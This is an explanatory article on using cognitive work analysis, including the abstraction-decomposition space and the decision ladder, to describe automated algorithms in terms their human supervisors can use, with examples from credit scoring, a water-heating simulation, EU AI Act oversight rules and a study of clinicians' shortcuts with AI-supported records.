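# Cognitive work analysis as a way to describe what automated algorithms do

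## What is cognitive work analysis, and why apply it to algorithms?

Cognitive work analysis is a family of methods for modelling work. Its models describe the purpose of the work, the principles and limits that govern it, the functions it involves, and the equipment or information people have to carry out those functions. They do not prescribe a fixed sequence of steps, as an instruction manual would. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues in Denmark developed the methods for nuclear power stations and similar plants. They worked in human factors engineering, which fits technical systems to the people who work with them. Researchers have since applied the same models to automated algorithms, from trading programs to text classifiers, so that the people who supervise an algorithm can understand its part in the work.

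### The supervisor's problem

A supervisor is anyone who sets, monitors, overrides or answers for an algorithm's work. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a machine-learning model, and a credit officer must sign each refusal. The bank's data scientists can give her the model's source code, the numerical weights it learned in training, and scores showing how much each input affected an applicant's result. Even if all of this is accurate, she may still be unable to do her job. She needs to know that the model estimates the chance of a missed payment within twelve months, not whether the applicant can afford the loan. She also needs to know that the bank trained it on salaried customers, so its estimate for a self-employed applicant deserves less trust. And she needs to know which work remains hers, such as checking a declared income or deciding how far a divorce explains two missed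 payments.

A description of an algorithm is in task-relevant terms when each item in it refers to something in the work that the supervisor is responsible for: a purpose, a principle or limit, a function, or a resource that serves a function. "Estimates the risk of default for salaried applicants" meets this definition, but "neural network with 40,000 weights" does not. "Input 17 contributed 0.08" meets it only once somebody connects input 17 to a function in lending. A lending expert who cannot program should be able to read the description and dispute it.

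Engineers call the officer's position supervisory control. The idea goes back to work on remotely operated machines in the 1960s by Thomas Sheridan and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A person gave a computer goals and limits, and the computer handled the moment-to-moment control. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result. She does little of the task by hand, so she learns about it mostly from displays and reports. If those cover only the computation, she may see a number change without being able to tell whether it matters.

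The usual remedy is explainable AI, a set of methods for making a model's behaviour understandable to people. Some developers use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. Others keep a large model and explain its output afterwards. A common way to do this is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output.

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs take the place of the players. In principle the method adds them one at a time, records how much each addition changes the prediction, and averages that change over every possible order of adding them. The resulting scores sum exactly to the output:

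f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is its average output, and φ₁ to φₙ are the scores of the n inputs. If the average estimated risk of default is 6% and this applicant's is 15%, the scores of his inputs add up to the difference of nine percentage points. For example, recent credit applications might account for five points and a short time at his address for four.

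Those scores show the officer where the nine points came from. They don't show her that "default" means a missed payment within a year, or that the training data left out the self-employed, because neither fact is an input. A work analysis of lending, however careful, cannot show which inputs the trained system relied on for this man. An officer who wants to contest a refusal would need both kinds of description.

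### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this understanding a legal requirement. Its amended rule on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations, monitor for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output) and to disregard, override or stop the system. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

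The bank's model would fall under the rule because the act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without having to give its credit officers any of this under Article 14.

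The article also doesn't specify the terms in which a provider should describe capacities and limitations. Technical guidance in the AAI Institute's *Human Oversight* assigns explanation methods to two of the duties, interpreting an output and deciding whether to disregard it. For understanding a system's capacities, it points to automated tracking of drift and falling performance. A drift chart can warn the officer that the model has got worse, but she would still have to ask what it has got worse at, and for whom. A description of the system also can't give her authority, which governance specialists cited in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say an overseer needs, along with training and AI literacy.

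### Origins at Risø

The Danish researchers came to a similar problem by studying accidents. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, traces the framework to the Electronics Department of Risø National Laboratory, which then did research to support nuclear power in Denmark. In the early 1960s, Rasmussen's group there studied the reliability of reactor equipment. The group found that it could design extremely reliable hardware, but accidents still occurred. To learn why, it examined 129 cases, 29 from the nuclear field and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters of them to human error. The errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated and that nobody could have written instructions for. The group concluded that in nearly all of these cases, the workers could have managed if they had known the actual state of the system.

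That judgement was made in hindsight, and it is easier to identify the missing information after an accident than to build a display that would have shown it. Still, the judgement changed what the group worked on. If people fail because they lack information about the system, designers need to know which information to give them and in what form.

Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen asked six professional technicians to think aloud while troubleshooting eight types of electronic instrument, each with a particular fault. The researchers recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept shifting their attention between the equipment's purpose and its physical makeup, and between the whole device and single components. They took different routes through the problem, but the researchers could plot them all on one map of the system. That map, supported by a similar study at a conventional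 power plant and by other people's research on problem solving, became the abstraction-decomposition space, whose five levels of abstraction run from purpose to physical form.

Six technicians from one trade are a narrow base for a general theory of work. Naikar reports two criticisms of the Risø programme by Kim Vicente, who later codified the framework: the group had tested few of its concepts in rigorous experiments, and nobody knew whether the concepts held for systems other than the ones they came from. Researchers later addressed part of this criticism with experiments on ecological interface design, a method of building displays that show the modelled constraints.

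Rasmussen's first book on the subject appeared in 1986. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990) set out a working version with seven dimensions in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, drawing on studies in process plants, electronic maintenance workshops, libraries, hospitals and manufacturing companies. Rasmussen, Annelise Mark Pejtersen and Len Goodstein published a fuller account in 1994 as *Cognitive Systems Engineering*. Vicente's *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999) explained each concept through a case study and organised the framework into five phases. These phases are very close to what results from merging two pairs of the 1990 dimensions. One pair described activity, in the language of the work and in the language of decision making, and the other described organisation, covering the division of work and management.

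### Normative, descriptive and formative models

Before Risø, analysing work mostly meant task analysis, which breaks a job into a sequence of acts. Rasmussen and colleagues accepted this for stable workplaces, but objected that in changing ones people choose among several ways of getting something done as the situation requires, so no single sequence represents the job. Watching people at work does not solve the problem, because they work by habit and an observer will not see the alternatives that nobody currently uses. Those alternatives become important when new technology arrives. After a bank buys a scoring model, the steps its credit officer used to follow largely disappear, but a person or the model still has to perform the function of judging whether an applicant will repay.

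Rasmussen distinguished three ways of modelling work. A normative model prescribes how people should work. For example, *Integrated System Design* (Naikar and Elix, 2016) recounts a field study by Bigley and Roberts of a large American fire department, where one procedure forbade teams to approach a fire from opposite sides because one team can push the fire into the other. A descriptive model records how people actually work. A firefighter in the same department told the researchers about an incident in which opposing hose streams had been the main tactic.

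A formative model describes the constraints that any successful way of working must respect, but leaves the choice of method open. For this fire, those constraints would include the fact that a hose stream can drive flames towards anyone on the far side, the aim of bringing everyone out unharmed, and the limits of the tools on the truck. The department already thought somewhat like this, since it considered a departure from procedure legitimate if it served the organisation's goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone.

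In cognitive work analysis, a constraint is anything that limits which actions can succeed, such as a physical law, a regulation, a purpose or the capacity of a device. Some constraints make an action impossible, as when a fire crew has no water left to spray. Others make it unacceptable, as when saving a warehouse would cost the lives of the people inside. Constraints still leave many courses of action open.

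The case for formative models is that they help people handle events nobody foresaw. *Task Analysis, Cognitive Task Analysis, Cognitive Work Analysis* (Vicente, 1995) argues that neither task analysis nor cognitive task analysis, which adds the mental side of the work, can deal with unanticipated demands. Designers cannot write procedures for events they did not imagine, and workers who have never met anything similar have no past solution to recall. The purposes of the work, the laws of physics and the capacities of the equipment usually stay the same during such events, so a description of them still gives people something to reason from.

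The word "usually" weakens that argument. An unforeseen event can change a constraint, as when a pump fails or a legislature changes the rules, and an analyst can miss a constraint from the start. A formative model also leaves a lot to the worker. Naikar and Elix themselves stress that people often have to adapt under time pressure, with conflicting goals and in fear of disaster. For a routine event, a good checklist is quicker to use than a formative model.

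The argument applies fairly directly to algorithms. Suppose a government orders a payment holiday during an economic crisis, and lenders stop recording missed instalments. The bank's model goes on producing scores, which may even improve. An officer who knows that the model uses payment history as a stand-in for the ability to repay can work out that it no longer indicates that ability. She could not work this out from the model's weights alone, because they have not changed.

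### The five phases

Each phase of the framework deals with a different kind of constraint. The last column of the table gives each phase's question, adapted to an algorithm such as the bank's.

| Phase | Question about work | Question about an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | What purposes, principles, functions and resources bound the work? | Which purpose and functions does it serve, and on what data and equipment does it depend? |
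| Control task analysis | What has to happen, in which situations, and what must someone know to decide? | Which steps between noticing and acting does it perform? |
| Strategies analysis | In what different ways can people do it? | Which method does it use, and what other methods remain if that one fails? |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who can do what, and how do they coordinate? | What has passed to the algorithm, what stays with people, and who can override it? |
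| Worker competencies analysis | What does the work demand of people, given human abilities and limits? | What must a supervisor know or notice in order to judge its output? |

The five phases move from the surroundings of the work towards the person doing it. The main tool for the second phase, which Naikar and Elix call activity analysis, is the decision ladder, a template of the steps between noticing an event and acting on it. Few projects give all five phases equal attention. Naikar describes the framework as hard to learn and to perform well, and found in 2011 that the methods for the later phases most needed further development. Naikar and Elix would ideally derive the demands of the work from the first three phases, but they allow analysts with limited time to use only work domain analysis, reasoning that it covers both novel and expected situations.

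Researchers were slow to include automation in these models. According to the abstract of *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, published work domain analyses had not explored how to represent automated components, even though problems between operators and automation were well documented. The study used a camera as its example. In *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination*, Li and Burns (2017) still found that the framework had been little explored as a way to help people and automation coordinate, and they tried it on automated financial trading.

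## How does the abstraction-decomposition space describe a system?

The abstraction-decomposition space is a grid that describes one work domain, the system or field of activity that people act on. Its rows run from the purpose of the work down to physical objects, and its columns run from the whole system to its components. The grid does not refer to any particular task or event. Analysts draw it during work domain analysis, the first of the five phases. The rows alone make up the abstraction hierarchy, which is the only part that many published studies report.

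### The five levels

The top level, functional purpose, contains the reasons the system exists and the external limits on it. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, illustrate the method with a home. A home exists to provide shelter, and its residents must obey the council's noise rules. Purposes at this level are lasting. Goals, such as getting the bathroom clean before guests arrive, depend on the situation, and analysts leave them to the second phase.

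The next level down, abstract function, contains the principles that govern whether the system can achieve its purposes, or the criteria people use to judge whether it does. In a physical plant, these are mainly the conservation of mass and energy. In a household, they include earning a set amount more than it spends each week and keeping chores below a set number of hours. These criteria apply to many functions at once, so the household can use them to divide its money and time between repairs, cooking and rest.

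Generalised functions are what has to happen for the system to achieve its purposes, described in the trade's ordinary terms and without reference to particular equipment. Cooking is a generalised function whether someone uses a stove or a microwave.

Physical function covers what the equipment can do and its limits. A radar can sense the range and bearing of objects around it, while an electronic support system, another military sensor, senses their bearing and identity. An analyst who enters only the devices' names leaves out this difference. A name can also mislead when a device has more than one function. In a nuclear plant, the same pump circulates fluid during production and heats it during start-up.

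Physical form, the lowest level, covers the objects themselves, including their number, appearance, material and location.

Rasmussen devised the original names of these levels for process plants and later suggested new ones. Naikar and her co-authors prefer the newer names because they fit other kinds of work better.

| Level | Newer label | Example from a home |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Functional purposes | Shelter, wellbeing, compliance with local laws |
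| Abstract function | Values and priority measures | Income above spending, limited chore time, hygiene |
| Generalised function | Purpose-related functions | Meals, rest, recreation, housework |
| Physical function | Object-related processes | What the rooms and appliances can do for storage, cooking or sleeping |
| Physical form | Physical objects | The rooms, their contents and their layout |

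Neither set of labels meant much to the military experts the Australian researchers worked with. On one project the labels became purposes, capability priorities, mission functions, physical functions and physical devices. Researchers who modelled the work of anaesthetists used purposes, balances, processes, physiology and anatomy. An analyst who wants credit officers to dispute a model of lending would also have good reason to rename the levels.

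### The whole and its parts

The columns of the grid differ in how much of the system they cover. In the model of a home, they run from the whole house to its rooms, and then to the contents of the rooms. In the row for generalised function, the entries for the house include meals and rest, those for the kitchen include storing and cooking food, and those for the dishwasher are washing, rinsing and drying.

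Moving across a row adds detail, while moving down a column changes the kind of description. Beginners often confuse the two, for instance by putting boiling pasta one level below cooking, although it is only an example of cooking. A related mistake is to divide an entry instead of the system, such as by treating boiling and frying as parts of cooking when they are kinds of cooking. Naikar and colleagues recommend splitting the system into parts first and then working out a separate hierarchy for each part.

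Few projects need all 15 cells of a grid with five rows and three columns. Rasmussen's studies found that people tend to consider the whole system when thinking about purposes and single components when thinking about equipment. Most of their reasoning runs along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Naikar and her co-authors advise analysts to fill the diagonal and add another cell only if it provides something new that the project can use. They also advise sketching the columns even for a study that will report only the rows. Otherwise an analyst can easily mix criteria for the whole plant with criteria for one pump, without fully describing either.

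### Reading the links

A means-ends link connects entries on adjacent levels. For any entry, the linked entries on the level above are the reasons for it (why), and those on the level below are the means of achieving it (how). The reasons for cooking include saving money, since a restaurant meal costs more, and the means is heating food. For heating food, the reason is cooking and the means is the stove.

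In the intended reading of the relation between generalised and abstract function, people do the housework in order to meet a criterion such as hygiene. The relation can be confusing because the criterion seems to describe how well people should do the housework, which would make it an answer to "how?" on the level above.

The links between functions and the means of achieving them are many-to-many. A stove, an oven and a microwave can each heat a meal, and one telephone line can carry a conversation or an internet connection. People therefore have to decide which means to use and how to share out scarce ones. They also have to watch for side effects. Cooking at home, for example, saves money but adds to the time spent on chores.

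Diagrams of these links don't show whether the linked items are alternatives or are all needed. Two lines running down from "writing" might lead to a pen and a pencil, either of which will do, or to a pen and paper, both of which the writer needs. The diagrams also omit some possible links. Some analysts draw the links that designers built into a system, and others draw those that workers used in a particular episode. Neither set is complete, because people find new uses for things. For example, Naikar and her co-authors point out that someone could drink the water from the dishwasher if necessary.

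### How it differs from other diagrams

The abstraction-decomposition space links resources to what they make possible. It has no order, unlike a flow chart, which shows steps in sequence. In Vicente's example of heating a house, a furnace and a fireplace are both means of achieving warmth, and both belong in the model. Going down to the basement and lighting a fire are also means of achieving warmth, but they are actions, so they belong in a description of tasks.

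An organisation chart shows who has authority over whom. It places a manager above a credit officer, but the two are not related as end and means.

The levels of an abstraction hierarchy all describe the same system, each in its own terms. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, give this as a defining property of the class of hierarchies that includes the abstraction hierarchy. A software stack is easy to mistake for an abstraction hierarchy because each layer relies on the one beneath it, but the layers are different pieces of software, and a programmer can replace one and keep the rest. The entire software stack of a bank's scoring system would fall within the lower levels of a model of lending.

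The abstraction hierarchy differs from others in that class because its levels are related as means and ends. Vicente and Rasmussen explain the advantage with a faulty television. A technician first considers the set's general functions and identifies the one that has failed, such as the power supply. She then examines only the components that serve it. A diagram of the set's physical parts would also let her narrow the search, but the parts inside one section of the cabinet may serve several functions, so some of them may have nothing to do with the fault.

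### A worked example: heating water

DURESS, short for Dual Reservoir System Simulation, is a research simulation of a small water-heating plant. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) describes it level by level, and researchers later used the simulation to test displays. Two streams of feedwater, each with a pump and three valves, can supply either of two tanks, and each tank has a heater. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from each.

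A single water tank illustrates the levels. Suppose a pump and a valve feed it water at 10 °C, a heater warms the water, and users draw it off at 40 °C. The functional purpose is to meet the demand for water at that temperature. The abstract functions are a mass balance and an energy balance. The generalised functions are supplying, storing, heating and removing water. The physical functions are the settings and capacities of the pump, valve, heater and tank, and the physical form is the appearance and position of each.

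The mass balance is:

change in stored mass per second = inflow − outflow

If 5 kg of water enters the tank each second and 5 kg leaves, the amount in the tank stays the same. The heat needed at a steady flow is:

heating power = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.18 kilojoules, which is water's specific heat. Heating 5 kg of water per second by 30 °C therefore takes 5 × 4.18 × 30, or about 627 kilowatts, if no heat escapes through the tank walls.

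These two relations explain why an operator should settle the volume before the temperature, which a diagram of pipes and valves does not show. Suppose she sets the temperature first, then raises the inflow to 6 kg/s to get more water in the tank, without touching the heater. The same 627 kW now warms each kilogram by only 25 °C, so the tank cools towards 35 °C and she has to correct the temperature again. Turning up the heater, however, has no effect on the amount of water. In the hierarchy, the temperature purpose links down to both balances, and the volume purpose links only to the mass balance. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a study of a similar system by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak, in which most people had learned to settle the volume first after 12 trials.

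That connection comes from physics, but others in DURESS come from its design. Because either stream can feed either tank, opening a valve to send more water to one tank may take water from the other. The designers could have avoided this by giving each tank its own stream, but then a blocked pump would have left one tank with no supply.

Now suppose the inflow meter reads 5 kg/s, the outflow meter reads 4 kg/s, and the level gauge shows that the tank is gaining 0.6 kg/s. No reading looks alarming on its own, and a low-level alarm would not sound because the level is rising. But the mass balance requires a gain of 1 kg/s, so 0.4 kg/s, or about 1.4 tonnes an hour, is unaccounted for.

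Because mass is conserved, the operator should doubt her assumptions that all the water passes through the metered pipes and that the instruments are right. The tank may be leaking, or one of the three readings may be wrong, and the energy balance can help her narrow down the cause. If the water in the tank is well mixed, any water that leaves has the same temperature as the water that stays, so the power needed to hold the tank at 40 °C depends on the inflow and not on the outflow. If the temperature is steady and the heater is drawing 627 kW, 5 kg/s is coming in, and she should suspect the outflow meter, the level gauge or a leak from the tank. If the heater is drawing only about 577 kW at that steady temperature, just 4.6 kg/s is coming in, which would point to the inflow meter or a leak in the pipe between the meter and the tank. To narrow the cause down further, she has to move down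 to the level of physical form and look for leaked water.

In their 1992 paper, Vicente and Rasmussen argue that an interface has to represent all the constraints relevant to the system's purposes, because nobody knows in advance which one will fail. Detecting a fault means detecting that a constraint no longer holds, and an operator can do this only if she can see every variable in the constraint. If the display left out the outflow, a gain of 0.6 kg/s would look normal. Vicente and Rasmussen admit that operators may still overlook or misread what the interface shows. They also concede in their 1990 paper that when a fault changes the system's structure, a new property that the designer never thought to display can become important.

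Bisantz and Vicente (1994), in *Making the Abstraction Hierarchy Concrete*, turned an abstraction hierarchy for a thermal-hydraulic process into a computer program. They kept the model of the plant separate from a fairly simple reasoning procedure, which contained no information about plants. A user described the system's state qualitatively, and the program generated lines of reasoning about control problems and various types of fault. According to Bisantz and Vicente, the model contained enough information to reason about unanticipated faults. The program is good evidence that analysts can make the hierarchy's levels and links precise enough for a machine to follow, at least when the hierarchy contains physical quantities. It is weaker evidence about how people reason, since they may not reason as the program did.

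### Physical laws and human intentions

The mass balance is a dependable test because it holds regardless of what anyone wants. Many work domains have few such constraints. Rasmussen and his co-authors placed domains on a scale from causal to intentional. In a causal domain, such as a process plant, physical laws largely determine what happens. In an intentional domain, such as a university, the main influences are the organisation's aims, its rules and conventions, and its members' values. A domain's place on the scale also depends on what the analyst is studying. A home is mostly causal to someone studying how the building keeps out rain, and mostly intentional to someone studying the family's wellbeing.

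Algorithms that score borrowers, sort police intelligence or trade shares work mainly in intentional domains. A model of such a domain still supports prediction. Naikar and colleagues imagine someone who earns $500 a week, spends $450 and is considering a hobby that would cost about $100. Anyone who knows that the household's income must exceed its spending can guess that he will decide against it. But he may take up the hobby anyway. The broken constraint can then mean a mistake, a deliberate exception or a change in the household's priorities, whereas the operator of the water tank only has to look for mistakes.

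A bank whose approved loans exceeded its limit for expected losses would face the same uncertainty. The scoring model might be faulty, but a manager might also have authorised an exception, or the board might have raised the limit. Parts of lending do resemble the tank, because every euro lent must be repaid, still owed or written off, and a missing sum is as informative as the missing 0.4 kg/s. No such equation determines how much risk is acceptable or which refusals are unfair. An abstraction hierarchy can include prudence and fairness as criteria and show the credit officer which functions affect them, but she must still use her judgement.

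Connections within a level are also less fixed in intentional domains. In a process plant, the pipes determine where water can flow. In a factory that makes separate items, operators can choose the order in which a machine takes jobs, as Kinsley, Sharit and Vicente observed in 1994. Similarly, a credit officer might check an applicant's income before or after looking at the score. An analyst can therefore draw the plant's flows once, but can draw the flows in lending only for particular situations.

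People in an intentional domain may also disagree about what it is for. When Rasmussen and his co-authors modelled a hospital, they gave patients and each professional group their own view of the same work. Burns and Vicente found that the groups involved in designing a nuclear plant's control room had very different aims at the top level but shared many physical components at the bottom. A borrower and a bank similarly share an application file. An analyst who interviews only the bank's staff may record fair treatment of applicants as an external legal limit, whereas the applicants would probably call it one of the purposes of lending.

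### How an analyst builds the model

Naikar and her co-authors divide the work into nine steps. The analyst first establishes the model's purpose and the project's own constraints. She then draws the boundary of the domain, which affects the rest of the analysis. For example, a television is one component of a home to the family that watches it, but the whole system to the person who repairs it. Next she considers whether the domain's constraints are mainly causal or intentional, and lists her sources of information, such as documents and experts.

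The analyst finds candidate entries by working through a list of questions for each level. For functional purpose, she might ask what needs the system satisfies and which laws apply to it. For abstract function, she might ask how people judge whether it is doing well, and for physical function, what each object can do. Experts usually answer with specific examples. In the home example, people might say they boiled pasta one day because they got back late and made a casserole another day because they had the day off. The analyst groups both dishes under cooking and notes that time influences what people cook. She lists the pot, casserole dish, stove and oven as physical objects. She then asks "why?" and "how?" about each entry to find its links and any missing entries.

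After sketching the grid, the analyst decides which cells are worth filling. The method allows for three versions, and she can improve the later ones through field observation, interviews, walkthroughs and table-top sessions with experts. A glossary is important because the entries are too short to be clear on their own. In the model of a home, for example, "wellbeing" stands for health, happiness and prosperity together, which a reader could not guess from the word.

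In the last step, the analyst validates the grid, for example by scenario mapping. The analyst takes an episode of work, real or invented, and marks on the grid each item that people considered. If credit officers discussing a farmer's application keep mentioning that his income arrives once a year, and the grid has no place for the timing of income, the analyst has found a gap.

Researchers have used this kind of mapping as evidence for the grid. Rasmussen and Jensen did this with electronics technicians, and in 1995 Vicente and his co-authors again found that every route people took fit on the grid. By then, Vicente and Rasmussen had listed similar results for expert programmers and nuclear plant operators. However, almost any remark will fit on a grid with broad enough categories, so a good fit does not prove that the entries are right. A harder test would use episodes that the analyst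 had not seen while building the model and count the remarks that did not fit.

### Ambiguity, reliability and cost

The best-known criticism of the levels is Lind's (2003) *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain*, which uses examples from power plants to argue that Rasmussen defined the levels and the relations between them too vaguely. Lind wanted analysts to give up the fixed number of levels and pay more attention to how they identify the levels in each case.

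Published models partly support this complaint. Naikar and colleagues document that some analysts list safety as a functional purpose, while others list it under abstract function. Some fill the level of generalised function with equipment-specific processes, such as the flow of water, although this level is supposed to be independent of equipment. Others use the level of physical function only to name the devices.

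Defenders of the method had already made some concessions about the number of levels. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote in 1992 that both the number and the content of the levels would vary between domains, and some analysts have used three or four. Naikar and her co-authors suggest basing the number on the concepts that workers use, and let analysts omit a level that the project does not need. But Rasmussen, the method's founder, later disagreed with its main codifier and became convinced that the five levels were both necessary and sufficient.

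Naikar and her co-authors respond to the criticism of vagueness by defining the terms more fully. They place safety as an aim under functional purpose, and a measure of safety, such as the number of injuries, under abstract function. They also report Reising's explanation for the entries about equipment, which is that those analysts had modelled an engineered system, such as a pasteurisation plant, and not the company that owned it. The system's only purpose was production, so the functions below that purpose were closely tied to the machinery. If Reising is right, some of the apparent confusion arises because analysts draw the system's boundary in different places, and an analyst can state where the boundary is.

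Naikar and her co-authors repeatedly allow analysts to depart from these definitions, however, if workers in the domain reason differently or another arrangement suits the project better. This is sensible for a practical project, but it means that two analysts can both follow the method and produce different models of the same domain. But Lind warned that any attempt to make the levels clearer would reduce the range of domains to which they apply. That would matter little for a water tank, but it could matter a good deal for lending or police intelligence, where analysts can use a scheme from nuclear power partly because its terms are loose.

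The results may therefore depend on who does the analysis. Naikar and her co-authors could not tell whether the variations they found came from real differences between systems or from a lack of clear definitions. They wrote the method down partly so that other researchers could test it. A direct test would be to have several analysts model the same domain separately, then compare their entries and links. A credit officer whose bank commissions one model from one analyst can't make that comparison, but she can reasonably ask to see the glossary and the sources, and to know whose purposes the analyst recorded.

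A more practical objection is that work domain analysis takes considerable time and effort, even for experts. In 2005, most of the people who could do it had either helped to develop it or learned it from someone who had. The Australian defence organisation where Naikar and her co-authors worked could not keep up with requests for it. Their remedies are the written method, the lists of questions, and permission to leave cells empty.

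The expense is also arguably justified because the analysis stays useful. The Australian group used cognitive work analysis both to compare rival designs for an airborne early-warning system and to design the team that would operate it. A bank might also be able to reuse its analysis, since the purposes of lending change more slowly than scoring models do. It would still have to pay someone to revise the lower levels whenever it replaced the model or the data.

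## How do the later phases describe decisions and shared work?

The abstraction-decomposition space leaves out who acts, when and in what order. The four later phases of cognitive work analysis add these gradually. The analyst treats a credit officer and a scoring model alike until she considers who does the work.

### The decision ladder

Control task analysis, the second phase, relies mainly on a diagram called the decision ladder. Its boxes are processing steps, such as observing or planning, and its ovals are the resulting states of knowledge. Naikar (2010), in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, traces the distinction to Rasmussen's studies of experienced workers in thermal power stations. He found that the workers said very little about how they reasoned. They mostly stated, or asked themselves, what they knew about the plant, their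 tasks and their actions. An analyst can therefore collect states of knowledge from what people say, but usually has to infer the processing between them.

Suppose a farmer who receives nearly all his income after the harvest applies to the bank for a loan. The table shows how the credit officer moves through the whole ladder.

| Processing step | Resulting state of knowledge | The farmer's application |
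|---|---|---|
| Activation | Alert | An application needs a decision. |
| Observation | Information | The officer has his accounts, his payment record and the model's score. |
| Identification | System state | He can repay over a year, but not in equal monthly instalments. |
| Interpretation (predicting consequences) | Options | A refusal would lose a sound borrower, monthly instalments would probably lead to missed payments, and yearly ones would tie up the bank's money for longer. |
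| Evaluation | Chosen goal and target state | Avoiding default matters more here than early repayment, so she aims for a loan with one payment after each harvest. |
| Task definition | Tasks and resources | She has to confirm his harvest income and prepare a non-standard contract. |
| Planning | Procedure | She will ask for three years of tax returns before she drafts anything. |
| Execution | | She sends the request. |

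The steps up to identification form the left leg of the ladder, where the officer analyses the situation. At the top she decides what to aim for, and on the right leg she plans and acts. The twelve monthly figures in the farmer's accounts are information, and somebody has to work out the system state from them, which is that he would miss an instalment in spring. The criteria in the abstraction hierarchy, such as prudence and fairness, apply at the top of the ladder. The officer may repeat this part several times, because the likely effects of one option can make her reconsider her aim.

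An analyst can also use the ladder to mark how much of the work an algorithm does. The bank's scoring model estimates risk, so it does part of the identification. If the bank's software also refuses every applicant above a certain risk, it determines the task as well, and nobody considers options or goals for those applicants. The officer might see the same score on the screen in either case.

Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, insist that the ladder describes the work and is not a model of anyone's mind. Each box specifies what has to be done, but not who does it or how. The states of knowledge also refer to the work, not to what is in a person's head or a computer. Elix and Naikar had earlier written the steps as questions that either a person or a program could answer, such as what is going on, what the options are and whether the current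 action is working.

The decision ladder looks like a fixed sequence from input to output, and critics of information-processing models object to describing thought that way. Naikar admitted in 2010 that the arrows are misleading. Rasmussen called the ladder an idealised description, and he was more interested in giving designers a useful template than in accurately describing human thinking. Ashoori and Burns later joined several ladders into a "decision wheel" to show how a team's activities run at the same time and affect one another. Researchers have also drawn separate ladders for an operator, a designer and a machine, and for trading algorithms.

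### Shunts and leaps

People go through the whole sequence mainly when a task is unfamiliar. Experienced workers skip large parts of it, enter it at different points and sometimes move backwards. Rasmussen's ladder includes these shortcuts, which *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026) traces to his studies of electronics troubleshooting.

A shunt goes from a processing step to a state of knowledge further along the ladder. For example, the officer may recognise the kind of contract the farmer needs while she is still reading his accounts, which takes her straight from observation to the task. A leap goes from one state of knowledge to another with no processing in between. If she has learned to associate "seasonal income" with "yearly payments", thinking of the first makes her think of the second.

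Shortcuts save time, and a skilled worker could hardly do without them, but they skip the steps at which someone might notice that a case is unusual. For example, yearly payments would not help the farmer if he had sold half his land since the last harvest.

When designers give software an automatic cut-off, they build in a leap from an estimate of risk to a refusal. The bank's managers presumably weighed options and goals when they chose the cut-off, but only for applicants in general. A supervisor can ask the managers when they last weighed these and which applicants they had in mind.

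Designers can also use a ladder to decide where people need help. *Leaps and shunts* reports interviews with six airline pilots and presents a ladder for an engine oil leak, as a basis for designing a flight-deck decision aid.

### Clinicians' shortcuts with and without AI

In the master's thesis *Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making*, Mehri (2025) of the University of Waterloo used decision ladders to compare reasoning with and without AI support. Mehri analysed interviews that a colleague, Krizia Francisco, had conducted with 14 primary-care clinicians in Ontario who had 5 to 37 years of experience.

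Each clinician talked through two invented cases. The complex case was a 29-year-old woman whose questionnaire indicated severe anxiety, and the simple one was a 48-year-old woman with a suspected urinary tract infection. The clinicians first described what they would do with an ordinary electronic record, then went through the same cases with a mock-up of an AI-supported record. The mock-up had filled in parts of the notes before the appointment, suggested actions, gave confidence scores and let the clinician approve, edit or decline each suggestion.

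Mehri coded the transcripts into processing steps and states of knowledge, and drew a ladder for each combination of case and record. A research assistant reviewed the coding. Mehri also estimated how many clinicians described each shortcut. A dash means Mehri did not list the shortcut for that combination.

| Shortcut | Anxiety, ordinary record | Anxiety, AI record | Infection, ordinary record | Infection, AI record |
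|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the detailed history of a familiar patient | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Not considering physical causes | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Repeating a drug that worked before | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ignoring the urine dipstick test as unreliable | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Relying on earlier tests or assuming no complications | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| Deciding faster for women than for men | – | – | 3 | 4 |
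| Leaving analysis, such as reading lab results, to the AI | – | 6 | – | – |
| Accepting the AI's treatment without re-evaluating it | – | – | – | 7 |
| Using AI summaries in place of an in-depth interview | – | – | – | 3 |

The columns add up to 13 reports of shortcuts for anxiety with the ordinary record and 19 with AI. For the infection, the total rises from 18 to 29. Almost all of the increase comes from shortcuts that are possible only with AI. Without those, the total for anxiety stays at 13 and the total for the infection rises from 18 to 19. The clinicians seem to have kept their old shortcuts and added new ones.

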